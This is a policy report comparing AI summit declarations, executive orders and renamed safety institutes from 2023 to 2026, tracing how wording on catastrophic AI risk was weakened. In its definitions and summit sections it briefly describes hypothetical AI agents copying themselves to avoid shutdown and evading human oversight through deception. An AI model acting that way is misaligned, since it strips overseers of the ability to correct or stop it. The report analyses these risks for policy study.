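# How governments, summits and companies softened their language on catastrophic AI risk, 2023–2026

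## What was acknowledged in 2023, and what counts as a retreat from it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI systems. In 2023, governments and the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems endorsed statements that this risk deserved attention at the highest level. During 2025 and early 2026, many of the same institutions weakened or dropped that language, or renamed the concern. The change is clearest between the international summits at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and in Paris in February 2025. Much of the language returned later in 2026.

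### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, defined them as versatile models whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the best ones then available. The model behind ChatGPT qualified in 2023, but AlphaFold did not, because it only predicts the shapes of proteins. The UK definition included the best models already on the market, whereas one that four AI companies had just given covered only models that *exceed* the best existing systems. The threshold rises as models improve, and some people disliked the term for that reason. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

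Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent told to finish a long project might copy itself onto other computers so that its operators cannot switch it off before it finishes. The UK government also described a slower route, in which organisations hand over one decision after another because AI systems are cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back becomes too costly.

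CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one example of CBRN misuse, a small group with little laboratory training uses a chatbot to plan the production of a toxin and find out why its first attempts failed. In 2023 the evidence for this risk was thin. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which drew on intelligence assessments, warned that AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks. It said they would still need materials, equipment and hands-on skill, though it assessed that these barriers were falling. The discussion paper added that nobody yet knew whether the models offered more help than a web search, since no study had controlled for it. By 2026 concern about biological weapons had grown, according to the International AI Safety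 Report, a scientific review supported by more than 30 countries (as reported in Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*).

A risk is catastrophic because of its size, whatever its cause. An AI-designed pathogen that starts a pandemic and kills millions would be a catastrophe, unlike an AI-run fraud that empties a few thousand bank accounts. The most extreme catastrophe would be human extinction. Weapons misuse and loss of control are the two routes to catastrophe that governments discussed most in 2023, but neither has to end in one. According to the UK government, losing control of an AI system becomes catastrophic only if that system has some power over critical systems, such as military or financial ones.

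### How the language reached governments

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of the three leading AI laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. US congressman Ted Lieu, Taiwan's then digital minister Audrey Tang and several professors at Chinese universities also signed. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

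The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. Their preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts shared that concern. The sentence gives no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. They signed as individuals, with their posts beside their names. Altman's signature is therefore good evidence of what he was willing to say in public in May 2023, but weaker evidence of what position OpenAI had adopted as a company.

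The British government adopted the language within days of the extinction statement, with help from industry. As late as March 2023 it had called specific regulation of the new models premature. In May the three chief executives met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that they discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one on 7 June, eight days after the statement. The government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited the experts' warning that AI might "endanger humanity" much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do, and included approving quotations from Hassabis and Amodei.

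Officials then narrowed the subject to misuse and loss of control, as they explained in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide for people following the preparations. They thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were better handled through domestic policy and existing international bodies, though participants did discuss such harms at the summit.

A week before the summit, the government released three papers on the risks. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, claimed in the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023) that no other country had formally summarised these risks. The strongest wording was in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), written by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. The paper found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier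 AI could pose an existential threat. It added that many experts thought this highly unlikely, since a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. It described three ways this might happen: a system pursues its goals against human interests and resists correction; one company's model runs so many key systems that its failure brings them all down; or people grow irreversibly dependent on systems they do not understand. It also warned that many of those predicting human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it.

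The main discussion paper was just as careful. It said many experts feared that a loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic", but a few pages later it called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". It described the "overarching risk" as a loss of public trust that would deny people the benefits of AI. The argument that these benefits are what is most at stake, which was prominent in 2025, was therefore already being made in 2023.

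In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction sentence in full. He described losing control of AI as a risk in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious and the developers themselves were giving the warning. He announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models, and said he would seek the first international statement on the nature of the risks. He also declined to "rush to regulate". The countries at Bletchley, including the United States and China, agreed such a statement on 1 November.

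The baseline is therefore lower than people often remember. In 2023 the British government's position was roughly that the worst outcomes were improbable and disputed, but too serious to ignore. A later British text that calls the risk uncertain is therefore not a retreat, and one that omits the word "extinction" drops a word that Sunak used only when quoting others.

### What the documents bind anyone to do

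The documents in this history differ a great deal in force, and a change of wording matters more in some than in others.

A summit declaration creates no legal duty, though the US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* notes that such texts may carry "significant moral or political weight". The UK Parliament's guide to procedure also distinguishes political from legal commitments, and notes that ministers need not tell Parliament when they make a non-binding agreement with another state. A document's title is weak evidence of whether it is binding. German Practice in International Law's *Germany directs attention to questions surrounding non-legally binding international agreements* (2021) records that some states use "memorandum of understanding" only for non-binding texts, while others use it for texts that contain binding obligations. Whether a text is binding depends on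 whether the parties meant to bind themselves, and at Bletchley they did not. Several participants said that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the federal government. It can reach private companies only through powers that the constitution or Congress has already given the president, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. President Biden used those powers broadly in his order of October 2023, which required developers of AI systems more powerful than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests.

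A statute binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it, and regulators and courts can enforce it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Legislators initially set the threshold at more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, which only a handful of models had reached.

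Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published safety policies by the time of the Bletchley summit. *Guidelines on Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, written by Duncan Hollis for the legal advisory committee of the Organization of American States, distinguishes agreements, in which parties consent to one another's commitments, from unilateral undertakings. Most company safety policies are unilateral, so the company can rewrite them when it likes. Outsiders can usually hold a company to its policy only if a contract repeats the commitment or a law against misleading the public applies.

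When negotiators cut a sentence about catastrophe from a declaration, they may drop a political commitment, but they don't remove any legal protection. A president who revokes an order, by contrast, can end a reporting duty immediately. Declarations and company policies are therefore the easiest places to soften language, and much of the softening is found there.

### A test for retreat

A difference between two texts counts as a retreat only if the later text comes from the same institution or series as the earlier one and is a comparable kind of document. A declaration can be compared with a later declaration, for example, or a safety policy with its next version. The change can be a retraction, an omission, a dilution or a relabelling.

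Imagine a technology ministry that publishes an AI strategy every year. This year's edition contains the warning: "Advanced AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and people could lose control of it. Either could kill millions."

| Change | What the ministry prints the following year |
|---|---|
| Retraction | "Last year we warned that AI could kill millions. We no longer believe this and withdraw the warning." |
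| Omission | A chapter on risks, as long as before, that covers only fraud and bias. |
| Dilution | "Advanced AI may raise safety challenges that merit further study." |
| Relabelling | "To protect national security, we will test AI models for their usefulness in making biological weapons." |

Retraction is the easiest of these to establish, since the institution announces it. Relabelling is the hardest, because it looks like an omission to anyone searching for the old words. A later text counts as relabelling only if it describes the same harm under a new name; a vague reference to "security" is not enough. Relabelling can also be partial. The ministry in the last row relabelled its concern about weapons but omitted its concern about control.

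Leaving out a risk counts as a retreat only if readers would expect the document to cover it. A plan for building data centres, for example, would not be expected to mention biological weapons. The organisers of the 2023 Bletchley summit similarly explained that they were concentrating on misuse and loss of control, and did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation by doing so. A critic who accepts that explanation should accept an equivalent one in 2025. But hosts choose their subjects, so if a series of summits begins with safety and moves on to investment, each declaration may suit its own meeting while the concern with safety disappears from the series. In that case the comparison should be between agendas, because a narrower or different agenda can itself be an omission.

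Authorship also makes it harder to identify a retreat. The UK government published *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its notes of the Bletchley roundtables, "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document". The main discussion paper and Annex A carry similar disclaimers. If a minister's later strategy is milder than what scientific advisers wrote in Annex A, the minister has not necessarily retreated, because ministers never adopted Annex A as policy.

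Elections complicate this further. Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and a new minister who says less about catastrophe than the last one may never have held the earlier view. The test treats the government as one continuing institution, so it can still count this as a retreat in the office's position, but it cannot show that any person changed their mind. A new government also does not always change the official line. In April 2025, under Labour, the 2023 discussion paper was still online and officials added a further annex of scenarios for 2030, according to the update log on the UK government (2023) page. The problem is greater for summits, because a different country hosts each one.

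The test also does not show why the wording was softened or whether the milder version was more accurate. A government could publish the same two texts whether it toned down a warning because the evidence had weakened or because a company had complained.

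## The summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi, compared

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and each ended with a declaration. The Seoul summit produced two, a short one by leaders and a longer statement by ministers the next day. Comparing these five texts is a good way to test whether governments softened their language, because the texts belong to one series and serve the same purpose.

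### The texts and the word counts

The British government published the first text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both Seoul texts. The French presidency released the Paris text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration.

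The counts below cover the body of each text, excluding titles, section headings, footnotes, annexes and lists of signatories. They include plurals and hyphenated forms, so "risks" and "risk-based" both count as "risk", but not related words such as "safe", "secure", "cybersecurity" and "inclusivity". Words in proper names also count, including the names of earlier summits. Lengths are approximate.

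| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 1,770 | 790 | 890 |
| Signatories | 28 countries, EU | 10 countries, EU | 27 countries, EU | 61 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency |
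| "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "severe" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "risk" | 18 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| "control" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "security" | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| "innovation" | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| "inclusive" | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The signatory figures for Paris and New Delhi vary by source, mostly because countries kept joining. France's list, released on the last day of the Paris summit, had 58 numbered countries, but Estonia appeared twice. It also named the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The figure of 61 countries is from Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), published two days later.

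The number of signatories in New Delhi rose from more than 70 on the Friday to 88 on the Saturday and 91 by the following Tuesday, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia then joined, bringing the total to 92, including the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counts these two organisations twice by giving the total as 92 countries plus the two organisations.

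They also count references to AI safety, finding 15 at Bletchley, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Adding the word "safe" to the table's counts gives the same figures for Bletchley and Paris, but 12 for Seoul. With either Seoul figure, the count falls from each summit to the next.

### Where the counts mislead

"Safety" appears about eleven times per thousand words in the Bletchley text and both Seoul texts, then about five times in the Paris text. Adjusting for length in this way turns the steady decline in Singh and colleagues' figures into two drops, one in Paris and another in New Delhi.

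The Paris figure is also inflated. One of the four uses of "safety" is in the name of the Bletchley summit, and another is in praise for the cooperation on AI safety there and in Seoul. A third is in "Trust and Safety", technology companies' name for their content moderation teams. The fourth is in a list of subjects for "global reflection", alongside gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. Governments did not announce new work on safety in any of the four.

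Counts of the word "security" are even less reliable. The Bletchley declaration uses the word only in "food security", although governments there singled out cybersecurity as a worry. Of the six uses in the Seoul ministers' statement, one is in the name of the UN Security Council and another concerns food and energy.

The word "control" disappears after Bletchley, but the Seoul ministerial statement described loss of control at greater length than any other text in the series. A search for the word misses this passage because it refers to systems that "evade human oversight".

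A declaration can also discuss a subject at length without using the word being counted. "Inclusive" appears six times in the Bletchley declaration and never in the New Delhi one, yet most of the New Delhi declaration is about giving more people and countries access to AI. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a report by the consultancy DGA Group, notes that "inclusivity" was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address but is missing from the final text.

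"Innovation" appears about four times per thousand words in both Seoul texts and slightly less often in Paris and New Delhi, so the counts also don't show that innovation simply displaced risk. The fall of "catastrophic" from one use to zero depends on a single clause. The wording around these terms is better evidence than the totals.

### Bletchley, November 2023

In the fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, governments said the most significant capabilities of frontier models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said the danger could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation.

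The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, although Singh and colleagues, like many others, describe Bletchley as a conversation about existential risk. The governments also gave no probability. They argued that nobody fully understood what the models could do, so the risks were hard to predict and learning about them was "especially urgent". This was close to the British government's own position at the time.

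Little of the declaration concerns catastrophic risk, which might surprise a reader who came to it from coverage of the summit. It opens with AI's benefits for health, education and the climate, and it calls fairness, bias, privacy and data protection "critically important". It also asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

Governments made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They said companies developing unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit harmful capabilities.

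The UK government called the Bletchley declaration a "landmark" in a written statement to Parliament. Critics at the time mostly complained that the summit paid too much attention to frontier AI and too little to harms already happening. Some critics of the Paris summit had the opposite complaint, that it had dropped catastrophic risk.

The Bletchley Declaration's main strength was its list of signatories. China, the United States, France and India all endorsed its sentence on catastrophic harm. France and India later hosted the two summits whose declarations left that sentence out. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024.

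### Seoul, May 2024

Judged by the leaders' declaration alone, the softening of language began in Seoul. The declaration does not use the words "catastrophic" or "severe", and it does not mention weapons or loss of control. It lists safety as one of three "interrelated goals", with innovation and inclusivity. The leaders did refer to a "broad range of risks", support the new AI safety institutes and attach an annex on cooperation in the science of AI safety.

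The ministers' statement of the following day is much more specific. It describes two ways in which a model could pose severe risks:

- It could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.
- It could evade human oversight, for instance by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

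The Bletchley Declaration mentioned "biotechnology" and "issues of control" without saying what might go wrong. The Seoul Ministerial Statement acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous systems and asked for more empirical data on them.

They then made the most concrete promise in the series. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They made these plans "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

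The phrase about mitigations in the ministers' wording means that the threshold depends on how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. A model that can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent could therefore be over the threshold even if its safeguards make it refuse every such request. This kind of threshold shows which models need strong protection, but not whether the protection works.

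The ministers stated only an ambition to propose thresholds. They did not promise to adopt any, or say what would happen if a developer crossed one. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* was therefore generous in describing the pledge as an agreement to set "red lines", a term that implies consequences for crossing them. Still, the ministers had named a subject, partners and a deadline, so anyone could check in February 2025 whether the proposals had arrived.

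The Seoul summit produced two texts, a leaders' declaration and a ministers' statement. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, presented the leaders' declaration as a step up from the ministerial-level agreement at Bletchley, according to Asia Business Daily. By that account, the ministers' statement is the closer counterpart to the Bletchley declaration. The statement also has a similar number of signatories and a similar scope to Bletchley's, and it was meant to turn the Seoul summit's priorities into "actionable items".

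On that comparison, Seoul was not a retreat from Bletchley. The ministers used "severe", a milder word than "catastrophic", but they described a more definite danger and promised to do more about it. They referred to models that could help terrorists make biological weapons, whereas Bletchley left "catastrophic harm" unspecified. The Seoul leaders' declaration is weaker than Bletchley's when read alone, but it was paired with the ministers' statement, so its omissions mean little.

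However, China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign either Seoul text. The most detailed statement on catastrophic risk in the series therefore lacked the signature of China, one of the two countries whose companies lead the field.

### Paris, February 2025

France chose the topics of its summit well before anyone negotiated the statement. In a November 2024 note, it told other EU members that the summit would cover five topics: public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance (Council of the European Union, *AI Action Summit*, 2024). The note lists AI's risks as misinformation, discrimination, citizens' rights, "malicious use", a lack of transparency and the digital divide. Malicious use could include weapons, but the note does not mention them or loss of control.

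The statement follows the plan. Its priorities are access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, work, environmental sustainability and international governance. It welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use and a platform for "public interest" AI. The only risks it mentions are risks "to information integrity".

The Paris statement covers the earlier summits in one sentence, in which the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on AI safety and added that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In UN resolutions, "notes" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The statement does not mention the severe-risk thresholds on which ministers had hoped to have proposals by then. It also omits the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio. The Seoul ministers had looked forward to the report's publication before Paris, and it came out just before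 the summit.

An early draft of the Paris statement went further on safety than the final text. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quoted the draft's promise of "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments" and reported that the work of the network of AI safety institutes had also dropped out. European governments discussed versions on 14, 21 and 31 January and received a final one on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

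That promise was gone by 30 January, the date on the draft that Transformer's article *Leaked* printed in full a week before the summit. The draft's safety paragraph is identical to the final one. The only change in the body of the text was from "XX countries" to "over 100 countries".

One sentence on governance was changed and then changed back, with no effect on safety. The leaked draft and the final text both take note of discussions in other forums. In the copy that EU delegations received on 7 February, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments had instead "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance.

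So negotiators had weakened the safety language at least eleven days before leaders arrived. US vice-president JD Vance's speech on the summit's second day cannot have caused this change, though drafters may have anticipated what Washington would accept. Hersey's *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (2025) reported that successive drafts also lowered ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. A wish for a text that many countries could sign would explain that pattern better than hostility to safety in particular.

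The changes between Seoul and Paris were omissions and dilutions, two of the four categories in the fourfold test. The Paris statement omitted the warnings about weapons and loss of control, as well as the threshold pledge. It was diluted during drafting, when "note" replaced "clear monitoring", and it also diluted the earlier language by treating safety as one question among many. The governments praised the earlier summits and retracted nothing, and the statement did not relabel the old dangers.

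The Paris declaration's omission of the Seoul ministers' pledge counts as a retreat. France had signed the pledge, which set the Paris summit as its deadline, so readers had good reason to expect at least a sentence on what had become of it. France could reply that the pledge fell outside its summit's subject, as the British hosts had said of bias and misinformation in 2023, but the deadline weakens that reply.

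The French hosts may have thought there was little to report. Anne Bouverot, the president's envoy for the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. According to the Council of the European Union's *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit* (2025), the French government afterwards called the summit a "diplomatic success" and an economic one, citing mainly the EU's announcement of an initiative to raise €200 billion of investment.

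Safety advocates were scathing. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a "wasted opportunity". Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the pledges "a step backwards", Deccan Herald reported. He had wanted the voluntary commitments turned into requirements to test systems before release. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, described the summit as a turn to "boosterism".

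Criticism also came from people with concerns other than catastrophe. Claire Fernandez of the digital rights organisation EDRi told Hersey that the summit had ignored its supposed subject, AI's harms to people and the environment. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" but wanted stronger efforts against systemic risks. Singh and colleagues report that Britain declined to sign because it found the text unclear on global governance and too weak on national security, which overlapped with some of these complaints. The United States also declined, but out of concern that regulation would hold back innovation.

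### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi declaration has seven sections on themes such as skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI. It does not mention the earlier summits. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in under 900 words. The signatories "take note" of something six times, usually a platform or set of principles that India had developed for the summit.

Its nearest approach to risk is half a sentence, in a section called "Secure and Trusted AI". The half-sentence resembles a line from Bletchley closely enough to set beside it:

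| | What governments should understand better | How pressing this is |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "these potential risks and ... actions to address them" | "especially urgent" |
| New Delhi | "the potential security aspects" | "remains important" |

Both passages begin with "deepening our understanding of". Diplomats often reuse such phrases because governments have already accepted them, a practice known as relying on agreed language. The shared opening makes the passages easy to compare, though it does not prove that the drafters worked from the Bletchley text. The later passage dilutes the Bletchley wording by replacing "risks" with "aspects" and dropping both the reference to action and the urgency.

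The New Delhi declaration omits the warnings about weapons and loss of control, as the Paris statement did, rather than restating them under the name of security. Singh and colleagues argue that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include AI's security implications. An AFP report carried in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), similarly treated the sentence as cautiously addressing dangers ranging from misinformation to devastating new pathogens. But the declaration names no such danger, and "security in AI systems", which it calls important, could equally mean protecting a hospital's software from hackers.

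The summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI, intended especially for developing countries. DGA Group reported that negotiators renamed it the "Trusted AI Commons". Its function stayed much the same, so a search of the outcome text for "safety" would miss some work on testing. The commons had not launched publicly when the summit ended.

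The revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) already has the new name. It went to EU governments on 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration. Its security sentence is the same as the final one. The later edits corrected spelling and grammar, turning "complimentarily" into "complementarity" and "work to fostering" into "work to foster".

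India then delayed the declaration's release by a day to collect more signatures, although the text was already settled. "We are just trying to maximise the number," the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters, according to eNCA. The EU signed but reportedly withheld support for some of the attached initiatives, which it thought duplicated UN work.

Companies made promises of their own in New Delhi. Thirteen developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Singh and colleagues. There were two, both voluntary. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* gives their titles:

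- "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" commits companies to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
- "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations" commits them to test their systems better in languages and cultures that existing tests neglect.

Fortune (2026) headed its account of the New Delhi commitments "A pair of safety commitments". The second is arguably a safety commitment, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. But neither requires a company to look for dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model that has them. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul, sixteen companies promised to develop safety frameworks. The New Delhi commitments, by contrast, omit severe risk altogether. They did not cancel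 the Seoul commitments, though, and a company could keep both.

Reactions to New Delhi were calmer than those to Paris, perhaps because people expected less. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described a summit series that had moved from AI safety towards adoption and development. Singh and colleagues saw this as an achievement because they thought it established spreading AI's benefits as a legitimate purpose for global cooperation, one that need not wait for safety questions to be settled. DGA Group noted that participants still discussed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control a good deal at side events, but hardly at all in the main public sessions.

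Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". The United States had refused to sign in Paris, and Kak thought its signature this time was a sign that the industry approved of the agenda. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, considered the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and hoped that countries would build binding ones on them.

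Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed New Delhi's 27 months later. These 26 governments had agreed that AI might cause catastrophic harm, yet they signed a text in which the word "risk" does not appear. The arrival of new participants therefore doesn't fully explain the change, although New Delhi had more than three times as many signatories. Many of the newcomers had never endorsed a warning about catastrophe and had more immediate concerns, such as affordable access to computing power. Some of the original signatories may have been just as worried as before but thought a summit declaration no longer worth arguing over. Their own policies and institutions are a better guide to how worried they were.

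## How governments changed their policies and renamed their AI safety bodies

During 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The president of the European Commission had quoted the extinction statement in 2023, but in 2025 spoke of AI mainly as a source of growth and independence. Canada's first AI minister said his country had focused too much on warnings. American and British officials still described AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks plainly, but said less about loss of control.

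The table classifies each change by the fourfold test and notes whether it followed an election.

| Change | Date | Type of retreat | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: revocation of Biden's AI order | January 2025 | Retraction of the order, though not of its claims about risk | New president, after an election |
| US: AI Safety Institute renamed | June 2025 | Relabelling of weapons and cyber risks; omission of loss of control | New administration |
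| US: AI Action Plan, compared with Biden's order | July 2025 | None on weapons and cyberattacks; dilution on loss of control; omission on open models | New administration |
| UK: AI Safety Institute renamed | February 2025 | Relabelling of weapons and cyber risks; mild dilution on loss of control | Sitting government, seven months after an election |
| UK: promised law on frontier AI | Promised 2024, still missing in July 2025 | None of the four: a delay | Sitting government |
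| EU: von der Leyen's annual speeches | 2023 to 2025 | Omission | Same president, reappointed in 2024 |
| Canada: AI minister's remarks | June 2025 | Dilution | New prime minister from the same party, after an election |
| International network of institutes renamed | December 2025 | Omission, in the name only | Member governments |

### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for roughly what the British called frontier AI. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and could pose "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. Biden's drafters gave three examples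 of how:

- It could make it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons.
- It could enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- It could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or concealment.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. The ministers at Seoul took the same approach seven months later.

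Legal duties depended on the order's definition. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. Until the government issued testing guidance, the reports had to cover any tests of whether a model could discover software vulnerabilities, copy and spread itself, or help people outside governments obtain biological weapons. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

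Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to assess within 180 days how AI might be misused to make CBRN weapons, and the Energy Department to build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. But most of the order dealt with other subjects, including discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and visas for foreign specialists, so a politician could dislike it without having any view on catastrophic risk.

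Soon after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Donald Trump promised to cancel it. The Republican platform of July 2024 called it a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as Fortune (2024) reported. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 items to be revoked. The opening paragraphs condemn diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but give no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

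Trump gave his reason three days later in Executive Order 14179, which declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with this policy. The administration argued that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Trump's order does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

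This was the clearest retraction by any government in this history, but Trump retracted a set of instructions. He did not argue that AI could not help someone build a weapon. Order 14179's silence on that risk is not strong evidence of indifference either, because the order fills two pages of the Federal Register, against 36 for Biden's. Its main purpose was to commission a longer plan within 180 days, and that plan is a fairer comparison with Biden's order.

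### The American institute loses its name

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Commerce Department. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the institute's staff had "notably not been invited" to the Paris summit and that many of them faced dismissal. Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, nevertheless praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing, according to Fortune (2025).

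In early March NIST sent a revised research agreement to the institute's outside partners, a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that the agency had told scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. If the report is right, the government asked outsiders to soften their wording, whereas governments usually soften their own. The deletion is an omission under the fourfold test, although the three phrases cover much more than catastrophic risk. A researcher who tests whether models can help with nerve agents could remove all three phrases and continue the same work.

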